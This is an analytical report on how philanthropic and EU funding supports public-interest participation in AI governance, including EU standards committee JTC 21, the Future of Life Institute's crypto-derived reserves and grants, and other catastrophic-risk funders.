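CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who seemed to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society.

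More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person each. American companies supplied nearly a quarter. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

According to the European Commission, however, JTC 21's own survey from March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey also covered nationality and gender, but the results are on an internal platform that outsiders can't open.

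The two counts may be closer than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures leave 29 of the 143 people outside its four main groups. If all 29 were public officials or independents, they, the academics and civil society would together make up 45 per cent of the total. They would become a majority if just seven of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about whose interests consultants represent, and consultants don't have to name their clients publicly.

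Neither count is complete. The Commission puts the total at more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn search missed at least about 50. People who advertise their committee work online may not be typical.

National committees are easier to study because a few publish their membership lists. Corporate interests accounted for 56 per cent of committee experts in France, 50 per cent in Britain and 58 per cent in the Netherlands, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Civil society accounted for 4 per cent in France and two of the 89 members in Britain, which still takes part in European standards work despite leaving the EU.

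These committees matter because national bodies have the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several committees, while a small charity can usually join only one. Dornier recalled seeing an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the national committee's agreed position.

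Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Where so few people write, one well-prepared drafter from a charity could have far more influence than would be expected from a 9 per cent share of seats.

SC 42 is probably less balanced than JTC 21. People who had sat on both committees said SC 42 was much less diverse, and when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a Huawei vice-president chaired it and company employees led many of its working groups. However, the latest figures for ISO as a whole date from 2004, when charities and similar groups made up 3 per cent of participants.

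Companies have good reasons to take part, since they will have to follow the standards and often know best whether a test is practical. The Commission argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI developers altogether. That is a fair reason not to ban them, though a weaker one for withholding their names.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission told her that it didn't know who employed the experts, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each one. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision from 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to press for more openness. The Ombudsman had earlier pointed out that the public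 lacked access to agendas and minutes. Public minutes would help small charities most, since one person could then follow several working groups without attending all of them.

### How the EU pays for other voices

A 2012 EU regulation gives four kinds of interest a right to take part in European standards work: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. One organisation represents each of them. They can join the discussions but can't vote on the final text. The European Commission gave these average yearly grants, which cover all of their standards work:

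| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

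Small businesses have commercial interests and may want lighter rules, so it is debatable whether SBS's grant pays for a public-interest voice. Excluding it lowers the total from €4.2 million to about €2.6 million. On the assumptions above, ETUC's share would pay for fewer than four full-time experts, who would have to cover machinery safety and much else besides AI.

The Commission says EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both could be right, because a grant may cover the meetings an organisation attends without paying for the ones it has to miss.

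The four categories also give no organisation a protected place to speak for children, migrants or people worried about losing control of advanced AI. Several groups take part without one, including the children's rights charity 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit. They can't count on the yearly EU grants, so foundation money matters more to them.

Individuals can apply to StandICT.eu, an EU programme that pays European experts to work on digital standards. One of its fellows, Anita Prinzie, is contributing to two of the harmonised standards for the AI Act, according to StandICT.eu (2026). The programme is meant to strengthen Europe's role in international standards, so a fellow doesn't necessarily represent the public interest. But a charity with a qualified expert could use the funding to supplement a small grant.

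### What philanthropy has paid for

The clearest example of a foundation funding public-interest participation in technical standards is the €118,800 grant that the European AI & Society Fund gave ANEC in January 2026. Spread over two years, the grant provides €59,400 a year, about 60 per cent of the cost of one full-time expert.

Open Philanthropy spent more, mostly on research. Besides the Berkeley grants already listed, it gave $20,000 to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in April 2022, bringing the total for the two Berkeley organisations to $1,468,000. That would fund roughly 13 years of one expert's time in Europe. The 2021 and 2022 grants were for developing and implementing AI standards. The 2024 grants were for risk management frameworks and the analysis of standards, according to Open Philanthropy (2024).

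Open Philanthropy's only published grant for standards work outside Berkeley was $200,000 to the AI Standards Lab. The grant may well have paid for drafting, but Good Ventures' description of it doesn't name a standards body. If all the money went to drafting, it would cover a little under two years of one expert's time.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, combines standards work with policy advice and ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. A grantmaker on Manifund was willing in principle to fund at least the next $300,000 of its funding gap, but worried that so many projects would strain its inexperienced leaders. Small groups often face this problem. Standards work takes years and rarely produces anything to show a donor, so they have good reason to take on more visible projects as well.

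General-support grants may also have paid for some standards work. If the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy spent 5 per cent of its $11.5 million grant on standards, for example, that would be about $575,000.

### Why safety experts went elsewhere

Donors worried about catastrophic risk had a reason to neglect JTC 21. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, not on the general-purpose models that worry these donors most. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those models, according to the European Parliament.

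Companies can instead follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's AI panel, chaired one of the code's working groups. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. A charity could contribute without joining a national standards body or waiting for a vote, but model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend.

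The code is also weaker than a harmonised standard, because following it doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

The American alternative was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST invited anyone to comment on the drafts, whereas ISO would have put them through national votes. Commenting might take a charity a few days, compared with a few years for the ISO process. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity later wrote a companion guide for developers of general-purpose models.

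In 2021 or 2022, Berkeley was a sensible place for a donor to fund work on frontier models and standards. That choice looks less complete now because JTC 21 is settling what terms such as "risk management" mean under the Act, and people who later write standards for general-purpose models will probably borrow from its texts, as JTC 21 borrowed from SC 42.

### Would more experts have sped up the work?

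CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the European standards for the AI Act, then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A year later they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

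The delay contributed to the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules, and the extra time may still be too short. Companies need at least 12 months to put such standards into practice, according to *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which is based on interviews with 23 companies. (Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI industry association.) For rules that start on 2 December 2027, companies would have needed the standards by 2 December 2026.

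Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers had only bought themselves more time. If so, better-staffed committees would just finish flawed requirements sooner.

Adding people to a committee that works by consensus can slow it down, because each newcomer may bring objections. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of reaching agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. But he also blamed the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered.

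The best-documented delay came from the argument over ISO/IEC 42001, not from charities. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, that argument held up the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some people the Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of stalling on purpose, but they offered no proof. Despite the delay, the SBS-led working group responsible for quality management produced the first standard to be published. This is only one case, but it suggests that a publicly funded organisation can lead a working group without making it slower than the others.

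CEN and CENELEC's remedy also suggests that they were short of drafters. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A few more charity employees with years of experience could have joined that group, while dozens of new commenters would have added to the comments it had to read.

Public-interest experts would probably have helped most if funders had paid them continuously from 2021, when JTC 21 began. An expert hired in 2027 may spend the first nine months waiting for documents and miss the important decisions on standards for high-risk systems, but could be ready before the Commission first requests standards for general-purpose models.

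## How much of the gap did the Future of Life Institute fill?

The Future of Life Institute helped fill the gap in Brussels and in diplomacy on autonomous weapons, mostly through its own staff's work. Its grants contributed less, and those it has named for work in the four arenas in 2023 and 2024 total about $725,000, around 4 per cent of its giving in those years. The institute is an American charity, founded in 2014, that campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from technology. It is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. One gift of cryptocurrency made it far richer than most campaign groups.

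### The Shiba Inu gift

In 2020 the institute spent less than $500,000, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects figures from the institute's tax filings. The following year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens with a nominal value of $665.8 million. Buterin says the institute received roughly $500 million from selling them.

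Charities generally record donated assets at their market value on the day they receive them. For tokens, that means multiplying the current price by the number of tokens. But the current price is only what the latest buyers paid, often for small amounts. Someone with a very large amount to sell soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less, and other owners may rush to sell too. Suppose a charity receives a million tokens priced at $1 each, then sells half of them for an average of 90 cents and the rest for 70 cents. It has raised $800,000 from a gift it recorded as $1 million.

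The institute's 2021 tax filing fits this explanation. The institute reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales, and subtracting that from $665.8 million leaves about $542 million. It lost another $90 million on asset sales in 2022. If some of the assets sold in 2022 were leftover tokens, the final proceeds would have been closer to Buterin's figure, though he may also have been rounding.

### Where the reserve is now

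The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. In 2022 it lost $150.8 million on investments and gave $372.7 million to charitable organisations, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. That giving would make it one of the largest AI funders in the world for the year, but much of the money seems to have gone to related charities that act as its reserve.

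The most important of these is the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity that had no employees in 2022. It received $162.6 million from related organisations that year, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces American charities' tax filings. The Future of Life Foundation received another $25 million, according to Cause IQ, a similar website. If the institute was the source of both amounts, they account for half of the $372.7 million. Some of the rest may have gone into donor-advised funds. Lightcone put $10 million into one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

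Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn made up Lightcone's board in 2022, and all four were also on the institute's five-member board. The reserve is outside the institute's accounts, but largely the same people control it. By the end of 2022 Lightcone held mostly publicly traded securities, so the reserve no longer depends on the price of Shiba Inu.

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, according to its audited *Financial Statements*. Lightcone gave it $45.2 million, more than 99 per cent of its revenue. The institute ended the year with $4.3 million of its own, enough for about five weeks at its 2025 rate of spending.

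These transfers are easy to miss in the annual reports. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) reports income of about $85,000 for that year and states that the endowment covered the rest of the spending. The tax filing for the same year lists revenue of $21.3 million. Nearly all of the difference is $21.05 million transferred from related organisations, which the institute counts as revenue in the tax filing but as its own savings in the annual report.

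The institute's accounts don't give Lightcone's current balance. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022. If it supplied all the related-party money in 2024 and 2025, gave nothing to anyone else and earned nothing on its investments, it had about $81 million left. That would last less than two years at the 2025 rate. Investment gains have probably made the money last longer, and the other half of the 2022 money may be another reserve. But the institute can't keep spending $46 million a year indefinitely without large new gifts or very good returns.

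Aguirre, the institute's executive director, also sits on the boards of Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. From their names, the Europe and Asia organizations seem meant for two of the neglected regions, but the accounts give no budget for either and list no money owed between either of them and the institute at the end of 2025. Some of the other organizations work on issues besides AI, such as Wise Ancestors, which works on conserving biodiversity.

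### How much did the institute spend abroad?

American charities report their foreign spending by region in Schedule F of Form 990, their annual tax filing. For 2024 the institute reported $3.9 million in foreign spending, or 22 per cent of its $17.4 million total, according to Siviq.

| Region | Grants | Other spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Britain | $331,550 | $2,702,355 | $3,033,905 |
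| Sub-Saharan Africa | $665,111 | $12,753 | $677,864 |
| Canada and Mexico | $10,000 | $88,679 | $98,679 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | None | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| South America | $15,000 | $10,545 | $25,545 |
| South Asia | $25,000 | None | $25,000 |
| Total | $1,046,661 | $2,849,332 | $3,895,993 |

The European figure probably overstates the institute's spending on advocacy there. Its largest item is $1,573,199 for policy work, but the institute's biggest contractor that year was Mithril Security, a French company, which received $1,452,708 for research and development on "compute security" (protecting the hardware that runs AI). Given the similar amounts, the institute probably recorded that contract as European policy work, which would leave about $120,000 of the item for anything else.

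Without the contract and the grants, about $1.25 million remains for the institute's own activities in Europe, which is still a lot for the field. Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI governance in continental Europe total $2.6 million over several years, so the institute could have matched them in a little over two years. The comparison is rough because the institute's figure includes Britain. The filing also counts 17 people in Europe, nearly half of a team of just over 35, and some may have worked on global communications.

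Schedule F also leaves out money that reaches foreign groups through American ones, because the tax filing counts that money as American. In 2024 the institute paid $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including one by The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded.

Lobbying registers give a less complete picture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the institute has an entry in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions describe their activities and funding. It also has one in the German parliament's register. Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) reports €0 of lobbying spending in Germany and no full-time equivalent staff for 2025, but names three people who lobby for the institute.

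The institute might have rounded the cost of three people occasionally meeting politicians down to €0, but its paid contractor is harder to explain. In 2025 the contractor followed the German debate on autonomous weapons and arranged meetings with members of the Bundestag and ministry staff, according to Lobbyregister (2025). The contractor may have reported the cost instead. The institute does disclose in its entry that it also lobbies through third parties, but someone who saw only the €0 figure would likely conclude that it paid for no lobbying in Germany.

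The German entry has at least become more open. An earlier version, Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2023), carried a notice that the institute had withheld some information. The 2026 version names Lightcone as the main donor and links to the audited accounts.

### Brussels

The institute mainly wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, but the final law does. According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article, the institute influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act during the negotiations. It won arguments against Google and Microsoft, and most people agreed that it had been effective, including some who disliked its focus on distant threats.

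Many others lobbied for the same rules, including governments and members of the European Parliament, so the law might have covered these models anyway. But the institute was already working on the subject when the EU had very few specialists in advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was mainly training such specialists, and most of its published European grants came after the Act had passed.

The institute kept working on general-purpose models after the vote. In June 2024, it still listed regulating them as its aim in Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024). A year later, it wanted the EU's code of practice to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025). The Future Society and two other groups later asked EU leaders for something similar. By June 2026, the institute had replaced its German lobby register entry on the code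 with one on autonomous weapons.

The institute also produces reference material that other groups use. It publishes Risto Uuk's newsletter on the AI Act, runs an online tool for exploring the law's text, and tracks which member states have named their national authorities. A rights group in Warsaw with one person working on AI can use all three for free. This may help the group more than a small grant would, because following the Act in this detail could take up most of that person's time.

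Grants were a smaller part of the institute's work in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future Society* (2023) records $365,000 in general support for that think tank, and its *The Future Society* (2024) records another $120,000. The $485,000 total is less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy's published grants put into continental Europe, but it was unrestricted funding for an established policy group, which those grants mostly didn't provide. The Future Society also works in the United States, so some of the money may have paid for work there.

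In 2025 the Future of Life Institute funded a project to mobilise four trade unions, ver.di and IG Metall in Germany and GSEE and ADEDY in Greece, against the misuse of AI. It was one of 14 projects in a programme worth up to $5 million, according to the institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*. The institute expected each grant to be between $100,000 and $500,000. Unions have millions of members and direct access to ministers, so a grant like this could reach people in Berlin and Athens that a think tank in Brussels can't. Most of the other projects seem to be American, including one on challenging big technology companies in Sacramento, or to have no particular region.

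The institute helped substantially in Brussels but much less in the national capitals. Its European policy work seems to have gone mainly into EU law and weapons. Its tracker can show that a national authority is late, but that doesn't pay for anyone in that country to act on it.

### The UN

Much of the institute's international work is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cover only non-military AI, so groups working on those two bodies tend to leave weapons out.

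The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) says that in 2023 the institute advised Costa Rica's government on a regional conference where Latin American countries jointly supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago and the Philippines then held their own conferences. In April 2024 the institute's staff took part in a meeting in Freetown, where Sierra Leone rallied West African states behind a treaty, and another in Vienna, attended by representatives of 144 states. The institute also wrote a guide to autonomous weapons for diplomats, which it says they welcomed at the UN General Assembly.

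The institute deserves only part of the credit, because the governments hosted these meetings and many other groups campaigned for the same treaty. The conferences also hadn't achieved their main goal by June 2026, when the institute was still asking Germany to start treaty negotiations. But they gave smaller countries a common position before any negotiations began, and this kind of advice is cheap. The institute's non-grant spending in sub-Saharan Africa was only $12,753 in the year of the Freetown conference, although this probably leaves out the salaries of staff who travelled from elsewhere.

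In September 2023, two months before the first AI safety summit in Britain, the institute also published recommendations that included a draft declaration and a proposal to meet every six months. Its own staff did this work too. Governments soon scheduled further summits in South Korea and France, but it isn't clear how far the hosts relied on the recommendations.

Its support for civilian AI governance at the UN was much smaller. In July 2024 it announced sixteen research grants of $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Six of them, worth $90,000, paid for designs for global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Haydn Belfield at Cambridge proposed an international agency and a "CERN for AI" that would centralise and monitor AGI development. Joshua Tan, of Oxford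 and the research group Metagov, proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories. José Villalobos Ruiz of Costa Rica worked on a treaty banning AGI that doesn't share human goals.

Governments can't create an international institution until someone has worked out what it would do, and the six designs were an inexpensive way to compare options. But $15,000 covers only a paper, and interesting a foreign ministry in it takes years of meetings. At $30 million, Harris and Deb's interim institution would have cost more than 300 times as much as all six designs together. The institute was therefore a serious participant in weapons diplomacy but a minor one in the rest of the UN's work on AI. None of its named grants in 2023 or 2024 was for work at the OECD.

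### Africa, Asia and Latin America

The other ten $15,000 grants paid for research on AI and the UN's development goals for poverty, health, energy and climate. More than 100 people or groups applied, most of them from the Global South. Seven of the grants went to institutions in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Colombia, Ethiopia and Kenya, and the other three went to Serbia, Slovenia and Britain.

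In its *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* (2024), the Future of Life Institute argued that AI companies justify building ever more powerful systems by promising to cure diseases and end poverty. If existing systems can already do much of this, it reasoned, the case for taking greater risks is weaker. Researchers had to choose one goal, measure how AI had affected it so far and project the effects to 2030, in a paper of about ten pages. They had less than four months between the funding decisions and the September deadline.

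These grants were largely symbolic as help with AI governance, though some of the subjects matter a great deal to the countries concerned. Andrés García-Suaza and colleagues in Bogotá studied which Colombian workers AI is likely to help or replace, and Patrick Owoche's team in Kenya looked at whether it can reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. A health ministry could use such findings, but they don't provide people who can draft an AI law or test a foreign model, and a single $15,000 payment can't keep a researcher on the subject for long.

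The $665,111 in grants to sub-Saharan Africa in 2024 could change that judgement. At most $60,000 went to the four development grants to African institutions, which leaves about $605,000. The tax data on Siviq don't name the recipients. If the rest paid for AI policy work, the institute spent more than five times the amount of Open Philanthropy's only published grant for such work in the Global South, and did so in one year. Some of the money may have supported the campaign for a weapons treaty. It may also have had nothing to do with AI, since the institute was then funding research on nuclear war and its effects on farming and food.

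The sixteen grants also show why counts by nationality and by address differ. The institute listed Villalobos Ruiz under Costa Rica in its announcement, but the only payment in its tax filing that matches his grant is $15,000 to Legal Priorities, the Boston charity behind the Institute for Law & AI, where he worked. Joel Christoph's grant appeared under France, though his university, the European University Institute, is in Florence.

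### Standards

Technical standards received the least. None of the institute's named grants in 2023 or 2024 was for standards work. The institute had a policy researcher, Tim Schreier, whose job title included "technical standards advisor" in both years, and it belonged to an AI safety consortium set up by NIST, the American standards agency. But it doesn't mention standards work among its achievements in either annual report, though it describes its other policy work in some detail.

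In 2023, the institute granted $600,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for the AI Policy Hub, a programme that trains graduate students. Any benefit to standards would have been indirect, although the programme is at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which also received Open Philanthropy's money for standards.

### Where the larger grants went

The sixteen organisations on the institute's 2023 grant list received about $8.6 million. FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit that later built manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, received the most, at $1,858,000. The Alignment Research Center, also in California, received $1,401,000 to test what advanced models can do. The Future Society received $365,000, or 4 per cent of the total. Two British groups, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford China Policy Lab, received $769,000 and $252,000 respectively.

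Like Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute gave most of its money in the United States, some in Britain and little elsewhere. The two funders had different strategies, which suggests that the pattern doesn't just reflect one organisation's preferences. California has many of the groups that can quickly use a million dollars for work on advanced AI, and most of the institute's larger grants were for technical research.

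The largest grant the Future of Life Institute highlighted in 2024 was $1,850,000 in general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association has an address in San Diego but wants to shape policy and build a research community, so part of its work may belong with the UN and OECD. If it spent a fifth of the grant on international policy, for example, that would be $370,000, four times as much as the six institution designs received. The Federation of American Scientists received the second-largest grant, $1,500,000 over 18 months to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biotechnology and other risks.

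The Elders received $294,160 for a project on "long-view leadership", in which politicians give more weight to distant consequences. The group includes former presidents, who can get meetings that a think tank can't. Its open letter with the institute attracted nearly 4,000 signatures, but AI was only one of the letter's four subjects, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

The institute's grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $7.5 million to $26.7 million. The audited accounts don't break down the 2025 total by recipient or region. If the four arenas again received 4 per cent, they got about $1.1 million in 2025. One large grant in Brussels or Nairobi could make this estimate far too low, but the projects in the $5 million programme suggest that at least some of the increase went to campaigning in the United States.

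### Buterin's criticism

In March 2026 Buterin, a major funder of the institute, criticised it, arguing that spending large sums on politics can backfire and lead to authoritarian and fragile solutions.

In response to concerns about donor influence, the institute says that Buterin is its largest donor by far, but that his gift was unconditional and he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". Its staff develop its policy positions, and its board checks that they fit the mission. This is a good answer to the concern that a cryptocurrency billionaire directs the institute's lobbying, but it doesn't address Buterin's own argument about what large political campaigns do regardless of who controls them.

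His argument applies better to the institute's American campaigns than to its work in the four arenas. The institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, more than Open Philanthropy's published grants for all four arenas over several years. Spending on that scale can provoke opponents to raise even more. In Europe, the institute's own activities cost roughly $1.25 million in 2024, and part of that went to explaining a law that elected politicians had already passed. The weapons conferences depended on governments that were free to ignore the institute's advice.

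The worry about authoritarian solutions is more relevant to some of the global institutions the institute has paid people to design. An agency that centralises AGI development would have great power over a technology that could itself give people great power, and enforcing a worldwide ban would probably require close monitoring of the largest data centres. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* cites critics who say that strict limits on open-source models, which anyone can download, could protect the largest companies from start-ups. However, the institute also paid for Tan's more decentralised design, and leaving AGI to a few private companies concentrates power too.

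The evidence on fragility is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill the institute supported, even though a broad coalition backed it. In Europe, lawmakers delayed much of the AI Act in 2026 but kept the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, the part the institute had worked on most. Those rules have so far held up better than one might expect from Buterin's argument.

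### What dependence on one gift means for grantees

Buterin's gift was unconditional, so his criticism doesn't oblige the institute to stop funding anyone. This gives grantees some protection they wouldn't have with a donor who approves each year's budget. But the criticism may make a second gift from him less likely, and the institute has few obvious replacements on the same scale. It did no fundraising in 2025, according to its auditors. It also refuses money from governments, big technology companies and any company trying to build AGI, including Anthropic. This policy protects its credibility in Brussels, where it argues against some of those companies, but rules out several of the largest possible sources of funding.

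The Future Society's second grant from the institute was a third the size of its first. If both were meant to last a year, the difference was $245,000, enough to pay two or three people. Even the larger 2025 programme committed money for only one year at a time, and the institute told applicants that requests for general support were unlikely to succeed. An organisation that needs a lawyer for as long as the EU takes to develop its enforcement practice would find it hard to plan on those terms.

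The institute also isn't fully independent of other catastrophic-risk funders. Tallinn, who sits on its board, gives to AI safety through other channels, and in 2024 the institute took part in a funding round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A group supported by both might have fewer independent sources of funding than appear in its accounts. The institute doesn't solve the problem Open Philanthropy identified in Europe, either. A Brussels think tank that adds it as a second funder gains some protection if the first one leaves, but both funders are American, so a critic of foreign influence could object to both.

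## What did the other funders add?

The other catastrophic-risk funders have funded work in all four arenas, but only with small sums. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.8 million for six groups in these arenas, or 5.4 per cent of that year's round. Large public-interest funds have promised far more money, though most of it seems to be for the United States or for purposes other than governance. Staff and shareholders of AI companies could soon give more than all of these funders together, but a group that wants regulators to be tough on those companies may have to turn the money down.

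### Seven funders compared

Some of the amounts below cover biosecurity or nuclear weapons as well as AI. Those marked as estimates come from outside observers, not the funders.

| Funder | Yearly amount | Source of money | Method | Known reach outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50 million in 2025 | Many rich donors | Advises donors and runs its own funds | Britain and the EU code of practice |
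| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million in 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | Panels of evaluators | Britain and all four arenas |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million in 2025 | Unclear, but it has invested in Anthropic | Makes its own grants and investments | Mostly research groups |
| Founders Pledge | $10.8 million raised in 2025 | Entrepreneurs | Pooled fund and advice | Britain, Berlin and tests for the EU AI Office |
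| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million (estimate) | Several donors | Fast grants for urgent gaps | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million for AI safety in 2025 (estimate) | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Calls for technical research | Open to researchers worldwide |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million in 2026 (estimate) | Its stake in OpenAI | Runs its own programmes | Unclear |

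Longview Philanthropy's clearest contribution to the four arenas came in 2024, when it gave $733,000 to six European civil society organisations that the EU had invited to help draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The grants averaged about $122,000, enough for one or two people at each organisation to attend the workshops and comment on successive drafts. The money came from Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to any donor. Longview explained that the fund could pay quickly, and that such groups need many donors to stay credibly independent of any one interest.

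Longview is now closing the pool. It has granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since August 2022, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, so the six European groups received about a fifth of the total. Longview decided that a public fund took too much attention and that it was better at advising major donors. The decision makes sense for Longview, but it removes one of the few sources of funding for work on catastrophic risk that a Brussels group could describe as broadly based.

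Longview's private funds are larger and harder to track. Its Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Some of those organisations may well be European, but Longview shares the detailed report only with potential donors of more than $100,000. According to Longview, one of its programme officers covers AI governance in "middle powers" (countries with some influence over AI but no leading developer), as well as the possible moral claims of AI systems and what should happen after transformative AI arrives.

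Longview's published total for grants rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If the second half of the year matches the first, it will have directed an estimated $350 million in 2026.

Macroscopic Ventures is the only one of the seven with its headquarters in continental Europe. The Basel nonprofit grants and invests up to $100 million a year, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, but this total includes funding for animal welfare. The past grantees listed in EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* are mostly research organisations in the United States and Britain. One of them, the Cooperative AI Foundation, funded the small SIPRI study of AI agents and international security, so some of Macroscopic's money may have reached SIPRI in Stockholm indirectly.

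Founders Pledge supported the EU AI Office's manipulation tests and gave $100,000 to Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience for polling and media work to protect the country's AI Security Institute from political neglect. It also describes itself as one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks, including talks among Americans, Chinese and Russians. This diplomacy takes place outside the UN and the OECD.

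Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call offered up to $5 million or more per project to researchers anywhere, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The call was for technical research, such as how to control a model, so a lawyer in São Paulo drafting rules for models could not apply.

### Where one round of grants went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough detail for a proper count. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Future of Life Institute board member. In 2025, twelve evaluators in three panels estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much to trust each evaluator, software used these judgements to calculate the grant amounts, and he made some final adjustments.

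The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 entries but does not give their countries. Nearly all the grants are general support, so the table below sorts them by each recipient's main work.

| Where the work belongs | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | The Future Society ($336,000), SaferAI ($311,000), Stichting Legal Safety Lab ($101,000) | $748,000 |
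| UN and OECD | Simon Institute | $400,000 |
| Global South | ILINA | $369,000 |
| Standards | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $328,000 |
| **Four arenas together** | **6 entries** | **$1,845,000** |
| British AI policy | GovAI, Oxford China Policy Lab, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $2,351,000 |
| Everything else | 78 entries | About $30.1 million |

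The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts the course of AI, received a recommendation of $2,035,000, more than the six groups in the arenas combined.

A few entries could reasonably be classified differently. OAISIS ($251,000) helps people who want to report problems inside AI companies and is funded through a German charity. The Centre for AI Security and Access ($325,000) may do some work for poorer countries, and a Berkeley collaboration ($141,000) involves the centre that Open Philanthropy funded for standards. Adding all three would raise the total to about $2.6 million, or 7.5 per cent. The total excludes the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($336,000) because Singapore is a rich country. Epistea, a Czech association, will handle $864,000 for three projects, mostly technical research. That is more than the three European policy groups will receive.

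A share of 5.4 per cent is low, but the base includes technical research and biosecurity, so a comparison with American policy groups is more informative. Seven of them (the AI Policy Institute, RAND's technology and security centre, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Encode and the Secure AI Project) received recommendations totalling about $5.7 million, three times as much as the four arenas. From Open Philanthropy, two American recipients alone received 21 times as much as the arenas did. Tallinn's split is easy to defend in the simple model used earlier.

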